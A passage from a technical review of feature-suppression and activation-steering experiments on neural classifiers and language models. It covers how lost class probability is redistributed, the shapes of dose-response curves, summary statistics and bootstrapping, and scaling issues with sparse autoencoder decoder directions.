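Classes A and B from the previous section had logits of 3.5 and 2.0. Class C receives contributions of 1.0, 0.2 and 1.0 through the same three entries, so its logit is 2.2 and its R is 0.96. We again assume that all the biases are equal.

| α | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50, 2.00, 2.20 | 0.67, 0.15, 0.18 | A |
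| 0.5 | 2.18, 1.64, 1.72 | 0.45, 0.26, 0.29 | A |
| 0.8 | 1.38, 1.42, 1.43 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.34 | C |
| 1 | 0.85, 1.28, 1.24 | 0.25, 0.38, 0.37 | B |

C replaces A as the predicted class at α = 1.3/1.69, or 0.77, just before B would have at 0.78. But the edit weakens the first entry fastest, and C gets 1.0 of its score through that entry, while B gets only 0.4. B therefore passes C at α = 0.2/0.24, or 0.83, and stays ahead at higher α.

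If B and C had kept their original proportions, they would have had probabilities of 0.34 and 0.41 at α = 1. The actual values are 0.38 and 0.37, so the difference in how they use the weakened entries moved about 0.04 from C to B. Most of B's gain came from A's fall and would have happened without that difference.

B's probability more than doubles during the sweep, although its logit falls from 2.0 to 1.28. A rising probability therefore does not show that the edit strengthened a class, because the edit may have weakened that class less than the others.

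### Probabilities and predictions

An experimenter can track the average probability that each class receives or count how often each class comes first, and the results can differ widely. Suppose a hundred images are identical to the one in the table. At α = 0.5, A has already lost a third of its probability, but the predictions haven't changed. At α = 0.8 the classifier assigns all hundred images to C, and at α = 0.9 it assigns them all to B. The predictions switch completely twice, even though the probabilities of B and C stay within 0.01 of each other throughout.

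For church images, Flovik plots the distribution of predictions over the ten classes as α increases, and says the plot shows how the model's confidence is redistributed. Predictions and confidence are different quantities, so judging the network's confidence in its new predictions also requires the probabilities. The plot varied little across ten autoencoders trained from different random seeds, although each had learned different latents. The vision transformer's church predictions also moved to other classes.

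The agreement between autoencoders suggests that the destinations of the lost confidence depend mainly on the classifier. It doesn't show that the destinations depend on the church feature, because reallocation in fixed proportions would be just as stable. Flovik does not compare the plot with that baseline, although the comparison would need no further runs. For probabilities, the baseline is the fixed-proportions formula applied to each image. For predictions, it is each image's second most likely class before the edit.

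The near tie between B and C is only one possible outcome, because a classifier can also be very confident in its new prediction. *Delete and Retain* (2025) removes a class from a document classifier by unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. For most documents from the deleted class, the new label had a much higher probability than the next most likely one.

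### One destination or many

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how narrowly a latent directs probability. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text, and it classifies an image by comparing it with a list of possible descriptions. They used a list of 5,000 words, set one latent to a fixed value on every patch of the image, and recorded the change in each word's probability. Their steerability score squares these changes, adds them over the words and averages over the images:

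S_f = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_v (p̃_nv − p_nv)²

Here p_nv is the original probability of word v on image n, and p̃_nv is its probability after the edit. If all the probability moves to one word that started near zero, that word adds about 1 to the score. If it spreads evenly over ten such words, they add about 0.1 in total.

Joseph and colleagues raised the latents to 150, since larger values produced no further change. Of 12,000 layer-11 latents, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100, including the "dragon" latent, moved all the probability to a single concept. The "apache" latent spread probability over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Some latents affected hundreds or thousands of words. Others had almost no effect, possibly because the vocabulary lacked the right word or because they work only in combination with other latents.

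These figures describe amplification and don't carry over to suppression. Amplifying a latent shows what it promotes. Suppressing it shifts probability to whatever the rest of the image supports, so removing the dragon latent could spread probability over many words even though amplifying it concentrates probability on one.

A similar score would still be useful in a sweep. Each competitor's share is its gain divided by the true class's loss, and the score is the sum of the squared shares. At α = 1 in the worked example, B receives 56% of what A lost and C receives 44%, so the score is 0.51. The score is 1 if one class receives everything and 0.11 if nine classes share equally. It only makes sense if no competitor has lost probability, and a competitor can lose probability when it depends heavily on the same feature.

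### Destinations in real images

For the photograph of a church and a golf ball, suppressing the dominant church latent changed the classifier's prediction to "golf ball". Flovik's heat maps of individual latents show that the most active latent responded to the church building, the second to the golf ball and the third to the tower, so evidence for the golf ball was present before the church latent was suppressed.

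Flovik also compares Grad-CAM maps from before and after the edit. These maps mark the image regions that influence a class's score. The marked region moves from the tower to the golf ball, and Flovik interprets this as a shift in the model's attention. However, SALVE edits only the last layer, so every earlier layer processes the photograph exactly as before. If each map was computed for the class predicted at the time, as is common with Grad-CAM, the first is for "church" and the second is for "golf ball". Maps for those two classes could differ in this way even without the edit.

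Joseph and colleagues studied a case in which we know in advance where the lost confidence should go. Writing the word "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. They identified 495 latents associated with such writing, about 1% of the total, and set them to zero. Accuracy on one benchmark of these images rose from 54% to 79%, so many predictions moved from the written word to the object in the picture. Accuracy rose by 4 and 6 percentage points on two other benchmarks and fell by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This is good evidence that the latents carried the misleading text, but the test removed them as a group, so it cannot show what any single one did.

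In the bird experiment, Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier for 200 species on CLIP features, then suppressed latents, including the one for blue plumage, in individual photographs.

| Original prediction | Suppressed latent | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler |
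| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

In each case, the new species resembles the old one but lacks the suppressed trait. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often suppression gives this kind of result. They do support the labels that Stevens and colleagues gave the latents, because suppressing a latent that responded to something else, such as the background, would be unlikely to change the prediction from a blue jay to a similar bird without blue feathers.

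If suppressing the blue-feather latent changes the prediction from blue jay to nutcracker, the nutcracker is the species that scores highest without the latent. This doesn't show that the classifier uses the latent to recognise nutcrackers. The nutcracker's own score may even have fallen, provided it started fairly high and fell by less than the blue jay's. If the nutcracker was already the runner-up, almost any edit that lowered the blue jay's score enough would have led to the same prediction. An experimenter could check this by suppressing an unrelated latent that also supports the blue jay. If the prediction again changes to the nutcracker, the original change is little evidence about blue feathers in particular.

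Suppressing one latent can also shift confidence to several classes. Stevens and colleagues suppressed a latent for beds in a segmentation network, which labels every patch of an image. The network then labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table". Averaging over the whole bed would give a mixture of the two that describes neither part. An average over all the images of a class can mislead in the same way, so it helps to check where the confidence goes in individual images too.

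### The tower latent and the chain saws

Suppressing SALVE's tower latent lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, had little effect on churches, and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Enhancing the latent raised accuracy on petrol pumps and lowered it on chain saws. Flovik concludes that the network has learned a spurious negative correlation, so that the tower latent inhibits the chain saw class.

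A simpler explanation is that the edit lowered the score of a competing class. Suppose the network sometimes mistakes chain saws for petrol pumps. Lowering the petrol pump score would correct some of these mistakes, and raising it would cause new ones. Two hypothetical chain saw photographs show that this can happen even if the weakened entries support the chain saw class. In both, R is 0.3 for chain saw and 1.0 for petrol pump.

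| | Suppression, α = 0.5 | No edit | Enhancement, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, chain saw logit | 3.85 | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| Image 1, petrol pump logit | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Image 2, chain saw logit | 3.85 | 4.0 | 4.15 |
| Image 2, petrol pump logit | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Correct predictions | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Suppression lowers the chain saw logit in both images but still raises accuracy. Flovik treats the symmetry between suppression and enhancement as support for inhibition, but competition explains it equally well.

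The confusion matrices, which count how often the network mistakes one class for another, could help distinguish competition from inhibition. Competition is more likely if the chain saws that suppression corrects were previously labelled "petrol pump" or "church", while inhibition becomes more plausible if they were labelled as classes unrelated to towers.

Inhibition also has to be defined relative to a reference, and a natural one is the average over all ten classes. If w̄ is the average of the class weights, the alignments (w_i − w̄) · D_l must sum to zero. Assume that the tower latent is positive when a tower is present and supports churches and petrol pumps more than the average class. Its alignments with the other eight classes must then be negative on average. A negative value for chain saws would therefore not be unusual, and a specific inhibitory link would require a value well below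 those of the other unrelated classes. Flovik does not report these alignments, so competition remains the better default explanation.

### What a network without the class would predict

The lost confidence does not necessarily go where it would have gone if the network had never learned the suppressed class. Research on unlearning has tested this idea, because its aim is to imitate a network retrained without a class. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) starts by setting the removed class's probability to zero and dividing each of the others by 1 − p_y, which is the formula for fixed proportions at complete suppression.

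Retrained networks favoured similar classes more than this rule predicts. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles tended to label them as trucks. To measure the effect, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise truck images from the truck logit alone, then applied it to images of automobiles. With networks retrained without automobiles, the classifier identified 90% of the automobiles as trucks. With ten existing unlearning methods, the figure ranged from 7% to 77%. Accuracy on automobiles alone would not reveal these differences, so it is worth recording destinations in a suppression sweep as well.

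In *OSR*, Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026) also try to approximate a retrained network, using only the original network's output probabilities. They use images of the removed class to estimate how to divide its remaining probability among the other classes, because they think those classes' probabilities already contain information about which classes are alike. They report results competitive with full retraining. If the unedited output contains this much information, then lost confidence moving to a sensible class during a sweep is weak evidence about the suppressed feature until it has been compared with that output.

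Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues correct the fixed proportions by multiplying each remaining class's probability by exp(βs_k) and rescaling the results to sum to one. Here s_k is the similarity of class k to the removed class, and β sets the strength of the correction. A SALVE sweep also changes the proportions by an exponential factor, exp(−αR_k), but it can shift them in the opposite direction. Similar classes often share features, so they may have a high R_k and lose share as α grows. Suppose a classifier uses a latent for wheels to recognise both automobiles and trucks. Suppressing that latent lowers both scores, and the classifier might then label a photograph of an automobile as a ship. A network trained without automobiles would still have its wheel latent and would probably label the same photograph as a truck.

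## The shape of the curve and how to summarise it

As the dose increases, a class's accuracy or probability often stays high for a while, falls steeply and then levels off. This S-shape can come from the choice of measurement rather than from how the network uses the feature. When the edit comes just before the last layer, subtracting the feature changes the logits linearly with the dose, and the S appears only when the experimenter converts the logits into probabilities or counts correct predictions.

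### Straight lines before the last layer

Let k_i = u_l (w_i · D_l) be the amount that full removal of latent l takes from the logit of class i. Under subtraction,

z_i(s) = z_i(0) − s·k_i

Two runs determine this line for every image and class, one without an edit and one at s = 1. If the experimenter saves the logits from both, they can interpolate every intermediate result, including the flip doses. A single full ablation at this layer is therefore too coarse only if the experimenter records the predictions and discards the logits. Running the intermediate doses still takes little compute and helps check the code, because any logit that departs from the line at this layer indicates a bug.

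Suppose there are only two classes, the margin is m, and full removal lowers it by r. Then softmax gives

p_y(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − s·r)))

With m = 3 and r = 6, the margin falls evenly from 3 to −3. At doses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the probability is 0.95, 0.82, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.05. The curve is steepest where the margin is zero, and falls there at a rate of r/4. If r were 1, the probability would fall only from 0.95 to 0.88, and the curve would have no visible S shape.

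An accuracy curve counts flip doses, which gives it an S-shape for a different reason. An average probability combines the two effects and can take a shape that no single image has. If two images have r = 20 and midpoints at s = 0.3 and s = 0.7, each probability drops abruptly, but their average falls, nearly levels off around 0.5, and falls again.

SALVE's edit bends the lines wherever a weight reaches zero, and if most entries support the class, the class's logit falls more slowly after each bend. Some of the levelling off at high α therefore comes from the edit. Flovik calls the shape that both networks' curves share "a general property of the intervention method". If so, only the differences between the curves can be evidence about the features.

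### Probabilities that rise and then fall

The probability of a competing class need not rise steadily. Differentiating the softmax formula gives

(1/p_i) · dp_i/ds = k̄(s) − k_i, where k̄(s) = Σ_j p_j(s) k_j

Here k̄ is the average loss across classes, weighted by their current probabilities. A class gains probability while its loss k_i is below this average. But the average falls as the dose increases, because probability moves towards the classes with the smallest losses. A class with an intermediate k_i can therefore gain probability at first and lose it later.

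For example, the logits for the earlier photograph of a church were 10 for church, 8 for castle and 5 for garage, of which the tower latent contributed 6, 5 and 0 points respectively.

| s | Church | Castle | Garage | k̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 5.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 5.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 5.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 3.93 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.92 |

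Castle's probability peaks at about s = 0.57, where k̄ passes 5, and ends below its starting value. Its logit falls at a constant rate throughout, so a single mechanism can explain both the rise and the fall in probability.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a general result of this kind for language models. They study steering towards a concept by adding a vector v with strength β. In their simplified model, each context has its own vector h, which training can set freely, and the next-token scores are W(h + βv). They assume that training reproduces the token frequencies in the data exactly. They also divide the vocabulary into separate concepts and assume that each context contains tokens from only one. They define v as the average h over contexts with the target concept minus the average over contexts without it.

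In this model, almost every token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls as β increases, except that the tokens whose scores v raises most keep rising and those whose scores it raises least keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak before tokens within it. The target concept's total probability always rises, along an S-shaped curve. Since the scores are linear in β, these shapes all come from softmax. The theorem therefore applies most directly to an edit just before a classifier's last layer, although it was developed for language models.

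### When more layers follow the edit

The logits can gain new curvature only if there is a nonlinear step between the edit and the output, and even a normalisation step is enough. Layer normalisation divides an activation vector by the spread of its entries, which we can simplify to dividing it by its length. Suppose the tested feature contributes 4 units in one direction and another feature contributes 3 units at right angles to it.

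| Fraction removed | Before normalisation | Tested feature after | Other feature after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | (2, 3) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 1 | (0, 3) | 0 | 1.00 |

Removing half the feature reduces its normalised value by only 31%. The other feature grows by two thirds, although the edit doesn't target it. A class that depends on the other feature can therefore gain in logit as well as probability.

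A full transformer also has attention and feed-forward blocks after the edit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write its final scores as LN(h + βv + R(β)) multiplied by the output weights, where LN is the last normalisation and R(β) is what the later blocks add in response to the edit. Those blocks normalise their own inputs, so R(β) stays bounded while βv keeps growing. At extreme strengths the scores therefore approach a limit that depends only on v and the sign of β, and the model gives the same output distribution for every prompt. A plateau in a steering curve at those strengths reflects the steering vector, not the input. Fractional removal stops at s = 1, so it never approaches this limit.

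The predictions were tested on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to a model with 8 billion. The peaks in token probability appeared in all of them. The theory correctly predicted which tokens dominated at high strengths when the edit was at the final layer, but generally not when it was at an intermediate layer, where a linear theory would be expected to fail.

The S-shaped rise in concept probability appeared more often than not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this probability by sampling texts at each steering strength and having a second language model judge whether the concept was present. In one small model steered towards "evil", the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Stricter instructions to the judge removed most of that early rise. An experimenter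 who finds an odd shape should therefore check the measurement before looking for a mechanism in the network.

Logits can also stay nearly straight through many later layers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked language models yes-or-no questions about whether they would make certain statements. They steered the models towards a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. Their formula for the log-odds of the persona's answer is

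log-odds = aβ + b + γN^(1−δ)

where N is the number of examples and a, b, γ and δ are fitted constants. Log-odds that are linear in β give a sigmoid probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, steered at layer 12, predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. This is good evidence for an S-shape but weaker evidence for an exact line, since many S-shaped curves correlate highly with one another. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over 100 prompts, so individual prompts may behave differently.

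The relationship was linear only at steering strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At larger strengths, the probabilities moved back towards chance (0.5). A sweep of only the extremes would have made steering look ineffective.

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a suppression sweep with layers after the edit, though they used a network that compresses and rebuilds three-dimensional objects, not a classifier. They subtracted sparse autoencoder features from the compressed version in steps of 5%, using the same formula as fractional removal, and measured the squared error of the rebuilt object. Across 848,000 sweeps on 53,000 objects, the error typically grew slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

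Miao and colleagues conclude that the features behave like discrete states, either on or off. A linear decoder could not produce these curves, since its squared error would be a quadratic function of the dose, and the error's growth would never switch from speeding up to slowing down. Something after the edit must therefore be nonlinear, but it could be the output rather than the network's use of the feature. The decoder predicts whether each point in space lies inside the object, and such an output can saturate as a probability does. In a classifier, plotting each image's margin would avoid this ambiguity.

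### Slope, midpoint, area and plateau

Comparing many curves usually means reducing each one to a number. The common summary numbers correspond roughly to the different meanings of reliance.

The slope of the margin is the summary closest to the feature's contribution. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced it for language models as "steerability" in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They gave a model multiple-choice questions, steered it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded the logit of the answer that showed a target trait minus the logit of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the best-fit line through the average difference at each strength. They used logits because they expected logits to respond more linearly than probabilities. With fractional removal before the last layer, the slope is exactly −r, where r is the feature's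 contribution to the margin.

An average slope can hide opposite effects. The slopes Tan and colleagues computed for individual questions varied widely, and in several of the 40 datasets almost half the questions moved away from the target trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that about a third of questions overall moved away from the target trait, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the steering vector made little difference. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, which suggests that some traits do not correspond to a single direction.

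The same could happen in a suppression sweep. An average margin loss of 1 could mean that every image loses 1, or that two thirds lose 2 and the rest gain 1. Gains are possible with signed latents like SALVE's, because a latent may be positive on most churches but negative on some. The share of images whose margin grows is therefore worth reporting.

Slopes are also a weak summary when the response is an average loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, the average loss over the training data starts flat and grows with the square of the steering strength. Training has minimised that loss, so a small push in either direction barely changes it. A classifier's average loss over all classes could likewise start flat even if one class depended heavily on the feature.

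The midpoint measures fragility. For a single image ablated before the last layer, with one competitor, it is m/r, the margin divided by the contribution, so it depends on both. The midpoint in Bigelow and colleagues' formula also depends on more than a, the sensitivity to steering, because adding examples to the prompt moves the midpoint without changing a.

The area under the accuracy curve is an average of flip doses. If the sweep ends at dose A and no image flips back, then

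area = (1/N) Σ min(α*⁽ⁿ⁾, A), summed over the class's N images

where images misclassified from the start again count as zero. The area uses the whole curve and exists even when accuracy never reaches 50%. Its drawback is that it depends on A, and the experimenter chooses A.

The final level helps show whether the feature is necessary in the weaker sense, meaning necessary to the network as it stands. With fractional removal, the final level is the accuracy at s = 1, even if the curve has not levelled off. Steering has no full dose common to all images, so its final level may reflect general damage to the network.

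In pharmacological terms, the midpoint measures potency (the dose needed) and the total fall measures efficacy (the largest effect). Miao and colleagues separate the two by recording each curve's total change and rescaling the curve to run from 0 to 1. Features with a large total effect mostly had midpoints near 0.5. Features with a small effect had midpoints clustered on either side of 0.5, so a feature that hardly matters could look very potent if judged by its rescaled curve alone.

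### One dose can support either ranking

Two invented accuracy curves show what a single number can miss.

| s | Class P | Class Q | Accuracy lost by P, divided by that lost by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% | |
| 0.2 | 78% | 95% | 18 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 90% | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 74% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 68% | 30% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 68% | 6% | 0.31 |

An experimenter who tested only s = 0.4 would conclude that P relies more on its feature than Q does, and testing only s = 0.8 would lead to the opposite conclusion. Both measurements would be correct, because P's feature is more potent and Q's has greater efficacy.

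| Summary | P | Q | Class that seems more reliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost per 0.1 of dose, from 0 to 0.2 | 9 | 0.5 | P |
| Points lost per 0.1 of dose, line fitted to all six doses | 2.5 | 9.4 | Q |
| Dose at half of the class's own total fall | 0.16 | 0.70 | P |
| α50 | Not reached | 0.71 | Q |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 0.6 | 77% | 90% | P |
| Average accuracy from 0 to 1 | 73% | 68% | Q |
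| Accuracy at s = 1 | 68% | 6% | Q |

Even the same type of summary can rank two classes in either order, depending on how it is calculated. The slope depends on which doses the line covers, the midpoint depends on whether "half" means half of the class's own fall in accuracy or 50% accuracy, and the area depends on where the sweep ends.

Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found such reversals in real data. Pinto steered language models in ordinary chat and as agents, which call tools over several turns, and compared the effects. Researchers had summarised this comparison as the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. In one model it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Ratios can vary widely when the effects are small, but in four of the five cases the change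 with dose was larger than sampling error would explain.

Using areas did not resolve the disagreement. For the same model, the ratio of areas was 0.97 and the ratio at the highest dose was 1.11, and both 95% intervals excluded 1. Pinto recommends comparing fitted midpoints instead. The type of curve fitted did not change which midpoint was higher, but it changed the size of the difference by up to a factor of three. For a suppression sweep with closely spaced doses, interpolating the midpoint from the measured curve is safer than fitting one. A curve that falls and then partly recovers, as in some of Flovik's networks trained with large batches, may cross 50% more than once, and no single midpoint describes it.

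### Plotting the whole curve with its uncertainty

No single number preserves the whole comparison, so the curve should be the main result, with any summary numbers beside it. For removal just before the last layer, a scatter plot of each image's margin against its loss at s = 1 is also useful, because it separates the two quantities that the midpoint combines. If several classes could overtake the true one, the plot needs a margin-loss pair for each of them.

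The curve also needs an interval that shows how much it might change with a different sample of images. Bootstrapping provides one:

1. Draw N images at random from the class's N images, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each image's responses at all doses together, and recompute the curve and its summary numbers.
3. Repeat this several thousand times (Pinto used 10,000 repetitions).
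4. At each dose, and for each summary number, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Keeping an image's responses together matters because the same images appear at every dose, so a sample with unusually fragile images lowers the whole curve. When comparing two features on one class, the experimenter should use the same resampled images for both and compute the interval for the difference directly. Comparing two classes requires separate draws because their images are different. If a resampled curve never reaches 50%, its α50 is recorded as "above the highest dose tested", as it is for a single image with no crossing.

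A sweep locates the midpoint more precisely when the curve is steep. With 100 images, an accuracy of 50% has a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. Class Q loses 22 points per 0.1 of dose near its midpoint, so this uncertainty shifts α50 by about 0.05 either way. If the curve lost 5 points per 0.1 of dose, the same uncertainty would shift α50 by 0.2, and a difference of 0.1 between two such classes would mean little.

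The shaded bands on Flovik's church curves show a different kind of uncertainty, the standard deviation across the ten autoencoders. They indicate whether another autoencoder would have given a similar curve, but not whether another set of church photographs would have. To measure both kinds of uncertainty, an experimenter can bootstrap the images separately for each autoencoder and plot the ten curves with their intervals.

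## Comparing classes, features and models

Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls to 50% at α = 2 on churches and at α = 3 on golf balls. The lower threshold for churches suggests that the classifier relies more on its church feature, but only if a unit of α changes both features in the same way, which SALVE does not ensure. Even with comparable doses, a class can have a lower threshold because its margin over the next class is smaller. The threshold also measures potency (the dose needed for a given effect) rather than efficacy (the maximum effect), so the class that reaches 50% first may lose less accuracy at higher doses.

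### The arbitrary length of a decoder direction

The arbitrary scale of the latents, which already affected the choice of dominant feature, also affects α. Multiplying a decoder direction by k and dividing its latent by k leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged:

(u_l / k)(k·D_l) = u_l·D_l

SALVE's edit, however, depends on the decoder direction alone. The factor for entry j becomes max(0, 1 − αk|c_j|), which is the factor that the original direction gave at a dose of kα:

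z′_new(α) = z′_old(kα)

The suppression curve is therefore compressed towards zero dose, and α_crit, the flip dose and α50 all shrink to 1/k of their old values, even though the classifier and the rebuilt activations are the same. For class A from the earlier examples, k = 2 lowers α_crit (the dose at which the class's evidence reaches zero) from 2.0 to 1.0 and the flip dose from 0.78 to 0.39.

The training loss does not determine k. It is even lower for large values, because a longer decoder direction allows smaller latents, which reduce the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction error. Designers of sparse autoencoders usually prevent this. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fixes every decoder direction at length one, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) resets the lengths to one after each training step. *Sparse Autoencoders,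 Again?* (2025) instead adds a penalty on the decoder weights.

The code that Flovik prints for SALVE's autoencoder has two ordinary linear layers and no normalisation, so the final lengths of the directions depend on the initial weights, the learning rate and when training stops. They may also depend on the class, because lengthening a direction reduces the penalty more if its latent has a large total activation. Training may therefore lengthen the directions of strong, common features the most and lower their thresholds. The size of this effect is hard to predict, and Flovik does not report the lengths. Some of the differences between SALVE's classes could therefore be differences in scale.

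The correction is to multiply each class's α by the length of its decoder direction, which doesn't require retraining. If the church direction has a length of 1.5 and the golf ball direction 0.8, the church threshold rises from 2 to 3.0 and the golf ball threshold falls from 3 to 2.4, so golf balls now have the lower threshold.

### Doses with comparable units

Several doses don't depend on the length of the decoder direction, but equal doses mean something different for each.

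| Dose | Threshold after the decoder direction doubles in length | What equal doses have in common |
|---|---|---|
| SALVE's α | Halves | Nothing in general |
| α times the direction's length | Unchanged | The same α for directions of length one |
| Steering strength β | Halves | Nothing in general |
| β times the direction's length | Unchanged | The same distance moved |
| That distance divided by the typical activation length | Unchanged | The same relative distance moved |
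| Fraction removed, s | Unchanged | The same share of the feature removed |

Scaling feature directions to length one is enough to compare features under steering, but not under SALVE. Suppose such a direction spreads evenly over m entries, so that each has |c_j| = 1/√m, and a class gets all its evidence through those entries. The logit then reaches zero at α = √m, which is 2 for a direction spread over 4 entries and 10 for one spread over 100, even though both classes depend entirely on their feature's entries. SALVE's thresholds therefore partly measure how widely a feature spreads over the activation vector.

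The fraction removed avoids both problems and is the best default for comparing reliance. At s = 0.5, a strong feature loses more in absolute terms than a weak one, which is appropriate when measuring how much the class depends on the feature as it normally occurs. Distance is better for measuring how sensitive the classifier is to a change of a given size.

Comparing distances across networks requires a further correction, because activation vectors are longer in some networks and layers than in others. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) gave all the steering vectors at a layer of a language model the same length, but notes that this does not make coefficients comparable between layers or models. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the average activation length at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) divides by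 the length of the individual activation instead, and notes that edits that interpolate or rotate have no directly comparable dose. Fractional removal also interpolates, so matching it to steering requires computing how far it moves each image's activation.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to record decoder lengths and how a dose translates into a change in activations. They warn that a coefficient of one may be a stronger intervention in one autoencoder than in another. This applies to SALVE's comparison of ResNet-18 with the vision transformer, because Flovik trained the two autoencoders with different penalties and learning rates. The values of α are therefore not comparable between the two sets of curves. The transformer's wider spread of thresholds could also partly reflect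 a wider spread of decoder lengths.

Such choices can change the result of a comparison between language models. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed layer and coefficient, the effect seemed to grow steadily with model size. But the same coefficient moved activations by 12% to 27% of their length, with no clear relation to size. Wu and colleagues then set the strength relative to activation length, chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, and used a stricter outcome that compared the target concept with a control. The trend was no longer significant, with a slope of 0.31 per doubling of size and a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

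This does not show that units alone created the trend. When Wu and colleagues kept the stricter outcome but returned to raw units and a fixed layer and strength, the slope was 0.22, also not significant. They attribute the original trend to the combination of units, outcome measure and operating point. The intervals are also wide enough to be consistent with a moderate increase with size.

### Low thresholds without greater reliance

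A feature's threshold can depend on how many close neighbours it has. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) amplified individual autoencoder latents in language models and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation was −0.55 across 73 latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and weaker in most other conditions.

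Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing activations along one direction also moves them along similar directions, which contribute to the effect. They tested only amplification, but the same geometry applies to subtraction. If the church direction overlaps with directions for steeples and stained glass, subtracting it also removes some of the evidence the classifier uses from those directions. A low threshold may then reflect reliance on the whole group. An experimenter comparing two features can check this by reporting each feature's similarity to its nearest neighbours alongside its dose-response curve.

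Khan and colleagues' results also show how missing thresholds distort a comparison. At layer 20, 3% of the latents never reached the 10-point increase within the tested range, compared with 46% at layer 36. The average thresholds of the rest, 4.25 and 4.83, differ only slightly and don't reflect this gap. Khan and colleagues found that the latents that fell short at layer 36 still affected refusals, and conclude that these latents need larger coefficients than the test allowed. Since activation lengths vary with depth, the same coefficients may also have produced a smaller change relative to the activations at layer 36. The difference between the layers therefore need not mean that the model relies less on the latents at layer 36.

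### Ten autoencoders on one classifier

Chance in training had little effect on the curves for suppressing churches in Flovik's ten autoencoders. The autoencoders had the same design and loss, and only the random seed, initial weights and data order varied. They learned different latents, but the curves were nearly identical, and the same classes remained the most resistant to suppression.

The ten sets of latents may contain the same church direction even though they look different on a plot, because a latent's position in the list and its sign are both arbitrary. SALVE's edit depends on neither, which would explain why the curves match. Comparing the angles between the ten church directions would settle this. If the directions differed, the matching curves would be less reassuring, because they would suggest that the edit harms church classification almost regardless of the direction chosen.

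Research on language models makes shared directions plausible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Stable features, which almost always reappeared, accounted for most of the effect on GPT-2's predictions. Removing four times as many unstable features, which almost never reappeared, harmed the predictions much less. The unstable features still spanned similar subspaces in different runs, so the autoencoders had often divided the same region of activation space in different ways. SALVE's dominant latents are strong and consistently active on their classes, so they probably resemble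 the stable features.

The near-identical curves across seeds also suggest that the church direction had a similar length in each run. If it had been twice as long in one run, that run's curve would have fallen at half the dose. The comparison between classes could still be unfair, because all ten runs could have given churches a longer direction than golf balls.

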